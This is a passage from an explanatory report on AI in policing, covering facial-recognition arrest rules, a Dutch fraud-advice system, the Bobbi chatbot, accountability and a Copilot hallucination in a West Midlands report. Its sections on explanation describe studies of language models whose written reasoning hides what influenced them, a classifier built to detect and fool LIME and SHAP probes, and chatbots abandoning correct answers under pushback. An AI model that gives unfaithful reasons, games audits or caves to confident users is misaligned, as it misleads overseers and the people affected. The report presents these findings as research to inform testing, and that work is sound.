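Before an arrest, the investigator needs additional independent and reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA. A facial recognition match combined with a witness's choice from a line-up is not enough. Police cannot hold a photo line-up until a supervisor has confirmed that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and none of the photographs may come from the face search. Two commanders must then approve the arrest or warrant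 request in writing. Breaking the rules on facial recognition counts as major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

Requiring independent evidence probably does more good than requiring extra signatures. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they had introduced three sign-offs after Williams's arrest, but they arrested Porcha Woodruff over another false match in 2023. If the sign-offs were in force by then, they did not protect her. A witness had picked her out of a photo line-up, but under the new rules that identification and a face match together would not be enough to arrest her.

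Detroit also had to audit its cases back to 2017. According to the ACLU (2024), police must tell the prosecutor if a match, alone or with a line-up, was the only evidence behind an arrest or warrant, and the prosecutor can pass this on to the defence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the city may not weaken the protections until that period ends at the end of June 2028.

### State laws and federal rules

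Some states impose a few of the same duties by statute. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" where a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, which is more than the British test requires. The law does not specify what evidence the reviewer must see. Maryland's 2024 law also bars police from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause or a positive identification. Under this law, the detectives who sought Kimberlee Williams would have needed independent evidence.

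Other state laws deal with police reports drafted with generative AI. An officer can, for example, give the software the audio from a body camera and receive a draft account of the arrest. A Utah law passed in 2025 requires that such a report disclose the use of AI and that the officer certify having checked it for accuracy. California's law, passed the same year, also requires the officer's signature and makes the department keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. A signature alone would not show whether the officer had read the draft carefully, but the saved draft lets a lawyer see what the officer corrected.

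No federal statute sets general rules for police use of facial recognition. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest but does not specify how an officer should review a match. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind city police, so it would not have required Richard Jager in Reno to look for corroboration.

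### One match under three sets of rules

Suppose the search for the man who robbed the shop's till returns the wrong man, who was at work in another city that day. The table compares what police must do before and after arresting him.

| | EU now | EU from December 2027 | England and Wales | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the match | A person, if national law has not authorised a solely automated decision | Two people, unless the law exempts police | An operator and an investigator, under Home Office procedure | Two examiners and a supervisor |
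| What an arrest needs | A human decision that meets national law | The same, and more than the system's output | Reasonable grounds and necessity; Home Office procedure also calls for corroboration | Probable cause, independent evidence and two commanders' approval |
| What police record | Who searched, when and why | Also each search, in the police file | Who searched and when, and the grounds for arrest | A report on the match and its weaknesses, with signatures |
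| What the suspect learns | The reasons for arrest, and documents essential to challenge it | The same | The offence and why arrest is necessary | If charged, that police used a face search, through his lawyer |

In Europe, an arrested man has a right to documents that are essential for challenging his detention. These may include the face match, depending on how much the police relied on it. In England, the officer must tell him what he is suspected of and why an arrest is necessary, but has no specific duty to say that software supplied his name. In Detroit, the report goes to the judge and the prosecutor, and Michigan Public reports that the defence must also be told of the search. This helps a lawyer prepare for trial, but comes too late to help the man when officers arrive to arrest him.

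He is most likely to avoid arrest in Detroit, because investigators there have to stop if they find no independent evidence, and while looking for it they may discover that he was at work. English police should make similar enquiries, but the rule comes from Home Office procedure, which some investigators do not know. In the EU, the answer depends largely on national law. None of these rules expressly requires anyone to ask the man, before arresting him, where he was.

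## Can a machine listen to reasons and give them?

Some machines can listen to reasons and give them, within narrow limits. A program on the Dutch police's website questions people who think an online seller has cheated them, adjusts its advice to their answers and gives a reason if it advises them not to file a report. It can do this because experts wrote the law on one offence as a few dozen rules. Other chatbots use language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. They can discuss almost anything, but it is much harder to tell whether the reasons they give produced their answers.

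### Explanation, justification and contestation

An explanation describes how a system reached its output. A justification gives the legal and factual reasons that make a police action right. Contestation is the affected person's chance to challenge a decision and have it changed.

Suppose police arrest a man for robbing a shop and tell him that his photograph scored 0.87 against the CCTV still, above the threshold of 0.80. This accurately explains the match but does not justify the arrest, because a stranger who looks like the robber could score just as high. It also gives him no way to get the decision changed if he was at work in another city. Adding a map of which parts of the two faces were most alike would not help him get released.

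Police can also have a justification without an explanation. If fingerprints and phone records place the man in the shop, they have good grounds to arrest him even if no engineer can say why the software ranked his photograph first. People can also contest a decision successfully without an explanation. Chrisanna Elser got her summons cancelled in Colorado, but says nobody told her how the mistake had happened. A force that buys "explainable" software should therefore not assume that it will also have justifications for its decisions or a way for people to contest them.

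### The Dutch system for fraud reports

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about fake web shops and sellers who take the money and send nothing. People often left out important facts on the old online form, so analysts had to contact them with questions. Odekerken (2024) helped develop the system that now asks those questions, and describes it in *Arguing with incomplete information*. The system has been on the police website since September 2019, and people have used it more than 300,000 times.

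The person describes what happened in their own words. The software searches the text for preset word patterns and extracts facts such as "paid" or "not delivered". It shows these facts to the person, who can correct any mistakes, and then applies its rules.

The rules are defeasible, meaning that the conclusion usually follows from the facts but a counterargument can defeat it. In one of Odekerken's examples, John pays Fred for a bicycle, receives a tracking code and waits three days, but the bicycle doesn't arrive. John argues that Fred has defrauded him, because he paid, the code may be a trick and the bicycle will probably never come. An officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle may still arrive. This reply attacks only one step in John's argument, but his conclusion depends on that step. If John could show that the strike had ended before Fred posted anything,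 he would defeat the officer's argument and restore his own. The system accepts an argument only if other accepted arguments defeat every objection to it.

The real system has 43 rules. The main one follows the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Other rules connect these legal terms to fifteen simple facts that a person can confirm or deny. Depending on the answers, the system may accept the complaint, treat it as a civil dispute, refer it to a human expert or reject it.

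### Choosing the next question

Two simplified rules are enough to show how the system chooses its questions:

1. If the seller sent a fake tracking code, the seller used a deceptive trick.
2. If the buyer paid, nothing arrived and the seller used a deceptive trick, the buyer is a victim of fraud.

Suppose a woman writes that she agreed to buy a PlayStation online and has not received it after two weeks. The software records that nothing arrived. It has no information on whether she paid or whether the seller sent a fake code, which leaves four possibilities.

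| Did she pay? | Was there a fake code? | Do the rules support fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

A conclusion is stable if no answer the person could still give would change it. This one is not yet stable, because one row supports fraud and the others don't. A question is relevant if its answer could help make the conclusion stable, and both questions are relevant here. The system asks the relevant question with the highest priority, which in this case might be whether she paid.

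If she says no, only the last two rows remain. Neither supports fraud, so the system stops without asking about a tracking code. If she says yes, the first two rows remain. Only one of them supports fraud, so the system asks about the code, and her answer determines which row applies.

With fifteen facts, each of which the person may confirm, deny or leave open, there are 3^15 combinations, or about 14.3 million. Ruling out answers that contradict each other leaves 5,443,200. The system uses a shortcut instead of checking them all, and in Odekerken's tests it took 1.7 milliseconds on average. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shortcut is sound, meaning that any conclusion it reports as stable really is stable. It can miss some stable conclusions, so the person may have to answer an unnecessary question. That takes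 a minute of their time, which is better than stopping too early and possibly losing a victim her case.

### Advising someone not to file a report

To explain rejections, the developers worked out the smallest sets of facts that are enough to settle one. There were few enough sets for people to write an explanation for each. A typical explanation is that the case is probably not fraud because the person tried to buy from a trusted web shop. The system displays the first explanation that fits the person's answers. The wording is prewritten, but the facts it refers to do determine the advice. If two explanations fit, the person sees only one, and could disprove it without realising that the other still supports the rejection.

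The advice also has a partial justification, because the main rule follows the criminal code. That justification depends on the facts being correct, so it fails if, for example, a criminal has copied a trusted shop's website. The person can contest the facts that the software extracted, but she cannot add to the fifteen it recognises. If the seller cheated her in a way that nobody foresaw, even a perfect description in her first message may not affect the advice.

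The developers can add rules when they discover a gap. They did this for attempted fraud, where the buyer sees through the trick and doesn't pay, so the woman in the example might now have a case even if she had paid nothing. But buyers normally have to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before police accept a complaint, and with this change the experts found it hard to say whether the wait should apply to someone who never paid.

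Human analysts assess the complaints that people submit, usually without relying on the system's advice, and agree with it in about 85% of cases. Some disagreements arise because the analysts have later information, such as a finding that the shop was fraudulent. A more serious problem is that this comparison misses victims who accept bad advice and never submit a complaint. The average satisfaction score of 4.3 out of 5 does not reveal them either, because people rated the system immediately after using it, when few could have known whether its advice was right. Police could look for these victims by phoning a random sample of the people whom the system advised not to report.

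### Reasons make people trust the advice

Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that giving specific reasons substantially increased trust in the first study of citizens' trust in the Dutch system. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two larger, later experiments with a mock version of the system. The first, with 717 people, compared explaining the procedure, explaining the reasons for the advice, and doing both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second, with 1,005 people, tested instructions on how to get the result the person wanted. The researchers conclude that any form of explanation helps, perhaps because people see that the government has made an effort.

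This helps a force with sound advice, but if people respond to the effort and not to the content, a poor explanation may be nearly as convincing as a good one. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by Ellen Langer and two colleagues, reports a similar result with people waiting to use a photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with five pages, 60% agreed. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93%, about the same as a real reason did. With twenty pages, the empty reason had no effect, which suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake.

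A fraud victim has a lot at stake and may examine the advice carefully, but police officers have less reason to, since the advice usually concerns somebody else. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations. A better test of an explanation would give people both correct and incorrect advice and measure whether the explanation helps them tell the correct advice from the incorrect.

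### Bobbi, a police chatbot

In November 2025, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary began a trial of Bobbi, a chatbot that answers common non-emergency questions. Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025) calls this the first use of such technology in British policing. According to Banbury FM's *Police introduce AI Virtual Assistant for non-emergency questions* (2025), people cannot use Bobbi to report a crime or in place of the 999 emergency line, and human operators still deal with complex or sensitive matters. Henley Standard's *RoboCop* explains that Bobbi draws on the same information as human call handlers.

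Most of the published results come from Salesforce, which supplies the technology. Its *"Bobbi" Six Months On* reports 200 conversations a day, about 45% of which involve no human operator. The chatbot relies on 91 approved articles, cannot access the open internet and limits its answers to 350 words. It passes at least one serious offence a day to a human operator, and users rate it 4.6 out of 5. In one case, a 16-year-old boy whose father was making threats at home could not risk a phone call, so he typed a message. The software flagged the danger and offered him a chat with an operator, who sent officers.

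The boy's case shows a real benefit that a phone line could not easily have provided. But the company's figures leave out the serious cases that Bobbi missed. At 200 conversations a day, about 33,000 a year would end without human involvement. If staff read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found no missed emergencies, the true rate of missed emergencies would probably be below 0.3%, but that could still mean about 100 a year. The savings are also unclear. Salesforce claims that Bobbi handles the equivalent of 14,000 contacts a year and saves 3,266 hours, or 14 minutes per contact, but does not explain how the 14,000 relates to 200 conversations a day.

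Bobbi's answers can affect whether police ever hear of a crime, although officially it decides very little beyond which information to give and when to involve a person. Salesforce describes a woman who did not want to trouble the police about her son's problems at school and asked Bobbi whether they might be a criminal matter. She was grateful for the answer. If it had been wrong, she might have dropped the matter without the police knowing.

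Control-room software that suggests a question or a priority to a call handler poses less of this risk, because the handler can hear the caller and ask something else. The risk returns if handlers come to rely on the suggestions, or if a low priority keeps a call waiting in a queue that nobody checks. A force should measure how often the software gives too low a priority to calls that turn out to be urgent, because a count of minutes saved would not show those errors.

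### A fluent reason may not be the real one

When a language model explains an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may describe the process that produced the answer, or it may only resemble what people usually write to support such an answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the real causes of the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned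 it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account was not a sign of honesty.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked inside a model for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible, but the model had used a different method.

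Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments and may do better or worse, but the method still works and would suit the police. Suppose a chatbot gives a message about a violent partner a low priority and explains that the message mentions no weapon. A tester can add a weapon and see whether the priority rises. The tester can also keep the facts the same and change the caller's dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues varied dialect in this way in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) and found that language models were more likely to recommend convicting a hypothetical defendant who used African American English than one who used standard American English. An explanation that mentioned only the facts of the case would leave out the influence of dialect.

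People's explanations of their own behaviour are not always faithful either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. An officer who claims to have stopped a driver for speeding may be equally mistaken about the real cause. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge from machines, but it does less to excuse their unfaithful explanations, because testers can run the same software on thousands of altered cases to find out what influences it, which they cannot do with an officer. A police force loses this advantage if it accepts the chatbot's own account without such tests.

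### Added explanations and simple models

Engineers often add an explanation to a system that is too complicated to understand directly. One well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the system and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that a risk score depended mostly on the person's earlier arrests. The formula only approximates the system's behaviour near that case, and the people who build the system can exploit the difference. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that based its decisions about real defendants on race. It detected the altered copies that the explanation methods use and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations could hide the role of race.

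Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that important decisions should use models people can understand without an added explanation. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she points out, nobody would need the original. One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

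1. Predict an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict one for anybody aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences.
3. Otherwise, predict one for anybody with more than three.
4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, and they explain each prediction with complete fidelity because they are the model. Yet they predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record because of his age and sex, which nothing he says can change. That would be a poor justification for searching him, though the clarity of the rules at least makes the unfairness easy to see and argue about.

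The Dutch police have a system for suspicious web shops that also makes its reasons easy to check. It compares each shop with ones that analysts have already judged. Suppose an analyst decided that a shop was fraudulent because it had no terms and conditions page and had attracted some complaints, even though it offered a safe way to pay. A new shop with no terms, no safe payment and many complaints is worse on two points and better on none, so the system classifies it as fraudulent too. If no earlier judgment determines the result, the system reports the shop as undecided. An analyst must check every result and can correct factual errors, such as when the software mistakes a picture for a fake trustmark.

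Simple models do not suit every job. No short list of rules can compare two faces as accurately as a neural network, so police who want accurate matches have to accept some opacity. The fraud developers faced a similar choice and tried machine learning first. They dropped it partly because it could not explain its advice well and did not account for facts missing from people's first messages. They also lacked good training examples, because busy analysts had often not asked all the relevant questions.

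### Persuading people and listening to them

Language models have become very good at arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' minds about British policy issues. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about something neutral. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also persuaded 48% of those who initially opposed a policy to support it, while the different groups of human persuaders won over between 24% and 34%.

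The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Even after the debaters practised against the AI and studied its methods, it beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the two sides tied. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that also suggest AI persuades mainly through facts and evidence. The claims it presents need not be correct, however. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

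These results make it hard to deny that machines can hold a serious conversation, at least in writing. But they only measure how well the AI persuades people, which doesn't show that it can be persuaded itself. The researchers assigned the AI a position, and no argument from the other person could change that position. A persuasive police chatbot could be dangerous, because it could talk a victim out of reporting a crime or talk a driver with a good defence into paying a fine.

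A machine is open to reasons only if good reasons change its decision and bad ones do not. *SycEval* (2025), by Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. They asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. In 43.5% of cases, a chatbot replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 14.7% it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The first change resembles listening, but the second suggests that the chatbots sometimes simply gave in. A police chatbot with that weakness would favour confident liars over honest people who explain themselves badly.

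A police force could run a similar test on a system that handles appeals against speeding fines. It would submit different appeals against the same fine, such as one with a hospital record for a sick child, one that claims illness without any record, and one that complains at length and eloquently about speed cameras. The system should cancel the fine in the first case, request evidence in the second, and give no weight to the eloquence in the third. A system that passed could satisfy much of the working definition of a process people can reason with, provided it had the authority to cancel fines.

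### Can a robot be a police officer?

One argument against robot officers starts from the unplanned situations that Bittner considered central to police work. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people cope with new situations through bodily experience and a shared way of life, which nobody can reduce to rules. If he is right, a machine that follows rules will fail where an officer would improvise. The argument is strong against the Dutch system, which cannot take a sixteenth fact into account. It is weaker against language models, which learn from examples and can respond sensibly to messages that no programmer foresaw. But an officer at a wedding brawl has to notice who is reaching for a bottle and stand in the right place, as well as talk to people.

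In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons even if it always does the right thing. Better software would therefore not answer their objection. They compare the machine to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but kills for pleasure. Applied to policing, the argument implies that a robot could release an innocent man, but could not treat his innocence as a moral reason to do so, as a conscientious officer would.

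The innocent man has less reason to care why he is free than to care what the robot would do in other circumstances. An officer who cares about innocence will probably look for it in an unfamiliar case, while software may have learned a pattern that only happened to match innocence in the cases its makers tested. Testing can reduce this worry, but it can't cover every case. Human officers don't always look for innocence either. Richard Jager arrested Jason Killinger while holding Killinger's valid driving licence.

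*Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that reducing face-to-face encounters with officers is key to reducing police misconduct, and that robots and other technology could make policing more objective. It also calls for rules against new forms of abuse. But unlike a speed camera, a robot that confronts people does not remove the encounter, and there may be nobody present with the power to end it.

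A machine would not gain a police officer's authority just by being as capable as a good officer. A law professor may know far more about arrest than a new constable, but only the constable has a constable's powers, because the law gives them to the office and attaches duties to it. Miller (2025) examines whether robots can occupy such roles alongside humans in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*. The answer depends partly on ability, but also on whether the holder of the role can answer for how they use it.

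A society could give machines authority to be lenient but not to punish. Software might cancel a fine when the evidence supports the driver's excuse, and otherwise pass the case to a person. A human would then consider every appeal before it was rejected. Some drivers would learn to submit false hospital records, so staff would have to check a sample of the cancellations. That seems acceptable for fines, but the arrangement would suit arrests less well, because wrongly releasing a dangerous person could lead to somebody's death.

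### What became of the patrol robots

The patrol robots that cities and companies have tried so far are much simpler than the ones in this debate. Most are cameras on wheels, some with face or number-plate recognition. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Proof News, a non-profit outlet, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended.

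Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a robot that patrolled a park after less than ten months. The robot had identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. The police spent $128,080 on it and expected $60,533 back, according to Futurism. Futurism also reports that human officers constantly had to accompany a similar robot in New York's subway. San Antonio's airport dropped its robot after a month because it struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and did not respond efficiently to door alarms.

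These failures are weak evidence about whether a robot could reason with people, because most of the robots failed at simpler tasks. Some programmes may also have ended for other reasons. Salem, Oregon, ran out of money for its robots. Complaints about the car park they patrolled have fallen sharply, although traffic-calming measures may be the cause. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day. The robots' record is consistent with her view, but most of them failed at tasks too simple to test it. Knightscope, which supplied more of the robots than any other company, has since bought a firm that employs human guards, and it plans to combine them with its robots.

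One robot, on a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, did order a man named Adam Pioth to leave, and he posted a video of himself outwitting it. He kept coming back to visit the robots. After a while, he said, they stopped shouting that he was trespassing and would only pause, turn towards him and roll slowly on.

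## Who is accountable when a system cannot justify its decision?

When police wrongly arrest someone because of a computer's output, it may turn out that several people helped cause the arrest, but none of them is clearly to blame and nobody has to pay compensation. Causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation and owing reasons are separate matters, and the law can settle one without settling the others.

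In the earlier example, police arrest a lookalike for robbing a shop although he was at work in another city. The engineers who built the software, the operator who confirmed the match and the officer who made the arrest all helped cause the wrongful arrest. The operator is to blame only if she could have acted differently and knew, or should have found out, that something was wrong. If almost anyone would have mistaken one face for the other, she may have done her job well.

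The man may still deserve compensation. The law often makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit, even when the employers did nothing wrong, partly because they chose to run the activity and can spread the cost. He may also want to know why police came to his door, which he can reasonably ask even if the arrest was lawful and nobody owes him money. Answerability is the duty to give reasons to someone who can impose consequences, and a person can have that duty for someone else's mistake.

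### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this responsibility gap.

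Even though most face-matching software does not learn while police are using it, nobody can predict which innocent people it will pick out. It is much easier to predict how many. Nine of the 292 alerts in Western Australia's live trial were wrong, so a force that ran the same cameras for another five months should expect several more wrong alerts. The force would be choosing to expose people to that risk, even if it could not name them in advance.

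The main reply to Matthias is that institutions decide to deploy a system, and others can hold them accountable for that decision. *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) describes much American police technology as reckless in the criminal law sense, which is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who speeds past a school is reckless even without knowing which child might run out. Likewise, a police force that consciously disregards such a risk is reckless even if it could not have foreseen the particular mistake. Buying software is not always reckless, since its benefits and good precautions can justify the risk.

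The reply is weaker for unanticipated cases, because nobody has an error rate for them. In Ningbo, nobody had measured how often a bus advertisement showing a famous face would cross a junction. Still, a police force knows when it has no idea how often a system fails, and it can refuse to let that system trigger an arrest.

Responsibility can also disappear when managers, programmers and quality controllers all had a part in a system and nobody has settled which of them answers for a particular discriminatory decision. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this a "responsibility vacuum". A force can fill it by naming the responsible people in advance. Adensamer and Klausner also explain why the choice to buy a system deserves so much attention. In their example, a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows decides 3,000 cases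 a year. If software with the same bias guided 300 caseworkers, it could affect 900,000 people a year, and none of them could avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame and protecting the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

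AI-drafted police reports put officers in a similar position, because an officer is supposed to correct and sign each draft. According to the ACLU, Axon, the leading American supplier, advises departments to train officers and remind them that they are responsible for the final decisions. Axon also sells a chatbot that answers officers' questions about department policy. The company advertises "instant answers" but tells users to check them against the official policy. The ACLU calls this arrangement a trap because the chatbot saves time mainly for officers who skip that check.

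The ACLU compares it to the American B-17 bomber. According to the ACLU, more than 400 of the bombers were lost in nearly identical crash landings during the Second World War, and investigators blamed the pilots. A psychologist then noticed that the levers for the wing flaps and the landing gear were close together and looked the same. Giving the handles different shapes almost ended the problem.

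The comparison is fair to a point, but an officer can usually read a draft twice, while a tired pilot has only a moment to choose a lever. The officer was also at the scene, unlike someone who checks a face match from two photographs, so she should notice if the draft says the wrong man held the knife. The ACLU accepts that it is sometimes right to blame individuals for failing to check. A department that gives officers time to check can fairly discipline one who signs a false report unread. But the department shares the blame if it bought the software to get twice as many reports from each shift. Axon's guidance doesn't settle who pays compensation if a false report puts someone in jail.

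Axon offers an option that inserts nonsense into drafts so that officers have to read and edit them. According to the ACLU, departments often leave such safeguards off. A department that turned this one on could easily measure how many officers read what they sign, because unread drafts would still contain the nonsense.

British forces have a related problem with general-purpose chatbots. In October 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, warned police chiefs that officers could unknowingly commit misconduct, and even lose their jobs, where forces had not made clear which uses of AI they allowed. The watchdog is running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. One concerns a detective in Derbyshire, where the force had authorised Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in May 2025 for drafting and summarising but barred officers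 from entering operational or personal data. The detective allegedly used it to assess risk, create policy decisions and justify decisions (IOPC, 2026).

Thorne writes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the detective also faces a criminal investigation and that several rape convictions are under review. Nobody has brought charges. If the allegations are true, the detective broke written conditions and is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The force's supervision would still need examining, because the alleged misuse began in the month the force authorised Copilot, and the force referred the case to the watchdog more than a year later.

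Thorne reports that the head of Police.AI, a new national centre, has told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Checking each claim against the original evidence would use up some of the time the software saves. Thorne thinks the checking may still be necessary, because somebody has to be able to account for where the evidence came from.

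### A football match that never took place

In the West Midlands, blame for an AI error reached the chief constable. In October 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. Police had recommended the ban, largely because of violence around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 24 October they told the group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023.

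There was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists it as one of eight inaccuracies in the force's report. A member of the force told inspectors working for Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the claim came from a Copilot search. People may also have introduced errors. The report said there were 5,000 police officers in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that this was their figure for an Israeli match in Paris.

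The invented match did not cause the original ban, because the group made that decision on 16 October, eight days before it received the report containing it. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, a piece for the campaign group Liberty, oversimplifies by writing that the ban was based on intelligence Copilot had hallucinated. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The group also used the flawed report when it reconsidered the ban on 24 October. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment of the fans, which may be why nobody checked the invented match.

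Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the Home Affairs Committee in December that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping". In January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot, whose use appears to have been unauthorised. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since the MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before his second appearance.

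Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford but could not dismiss him, according to westmidlands.news. The local police and crime commissioner had that power but did not use it. Guildford retired that week and was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*.

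In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. A senior officer who led the work on it may have failed to ensure its accuracy. A staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC is investigating these three for possible gross misconduct and two other senior officers for possible lesser misconduct. It has made no findings, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

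Guildford did not know about the Copilot search, but he was in charge of the force and could have asked. That was enough for Parliament to demand an account from him, so someone can still be held to account for a software error. However, it took a national controversy to get that account. A driver who is wrongly fined cannot summon a chief constable, as Parliament did twice. Inspectors, parliamentary committees and misconduct investigators also do not award compensation to fans.

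The inquiries also found that people had failed to keep a record of reasons. Cooke could not establish exactly what Dutch police had told the force in an online meeting, because nobody recorded it and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

### Six candidates

Different people or bodies may have to take the blame, pay compensation and give reasons for a decision. The table lists six that might be held accountable, what each usually knows and controls, and what a court or regulator can do about each.

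| Candidate | Usually knows | Controls | What the law can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arresting officer | The briefing, and what the suspect says | Whether to arrest | Examine the grounds for suspicion; discipline; in the US, award damages unless the officer has immunity |
| Reviewer | The two images, but seldom the error rate | Whether the match goes further | Mostly discipline |
| Chief officer | What staff report, and what they would say if asked | Policy, training and supervision | Misconduct proceedings; in England, a claim for an officer's unlawful arrest |
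| Force or city | Test results, logs and complaints, if it keeps them | Whether and how to use the system | In England, fund that claim; in the US, pay only for a policy or custom |
| Vendor | How it built and tested the software | Design, updates and warnings | Enforce its contract; in some cases, product liability |
| Legislature | Evidence from inquiries and past harm | Powers, safeguards and remedies | Very little; voters can replace its members |

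The gap between control and knowledge is widest for the reviewer, who can stop a match but often does not know how reliable the system is. Adensamer and Klausner argue that people can never be responsible for more than they are able to decide. They still worry about moving responsibility away from individual police officers, because officers who discriminate are already hard to discipline.

The police force using a system often knows most about how it performs. According to Cardoso, Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council built risk-scoring models from a database covering more than 90% of Bristol's population. They shut down two of the models after years of use, when the scores proved inaccurate. They had not told residents about any of this, so a family with a wrong score would not have known to complain.

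Although a legislature knows the least about any single arrest, it can set the rules on who pays compensation for wrongful ones. Courts cannot order Parliament to compensate someone for failing to regulate face searches. They can find that police broke existing law, as the Court of Appeal did in Bridges, but Parliament decides whether to improve that law.

### Whose suspicion counts

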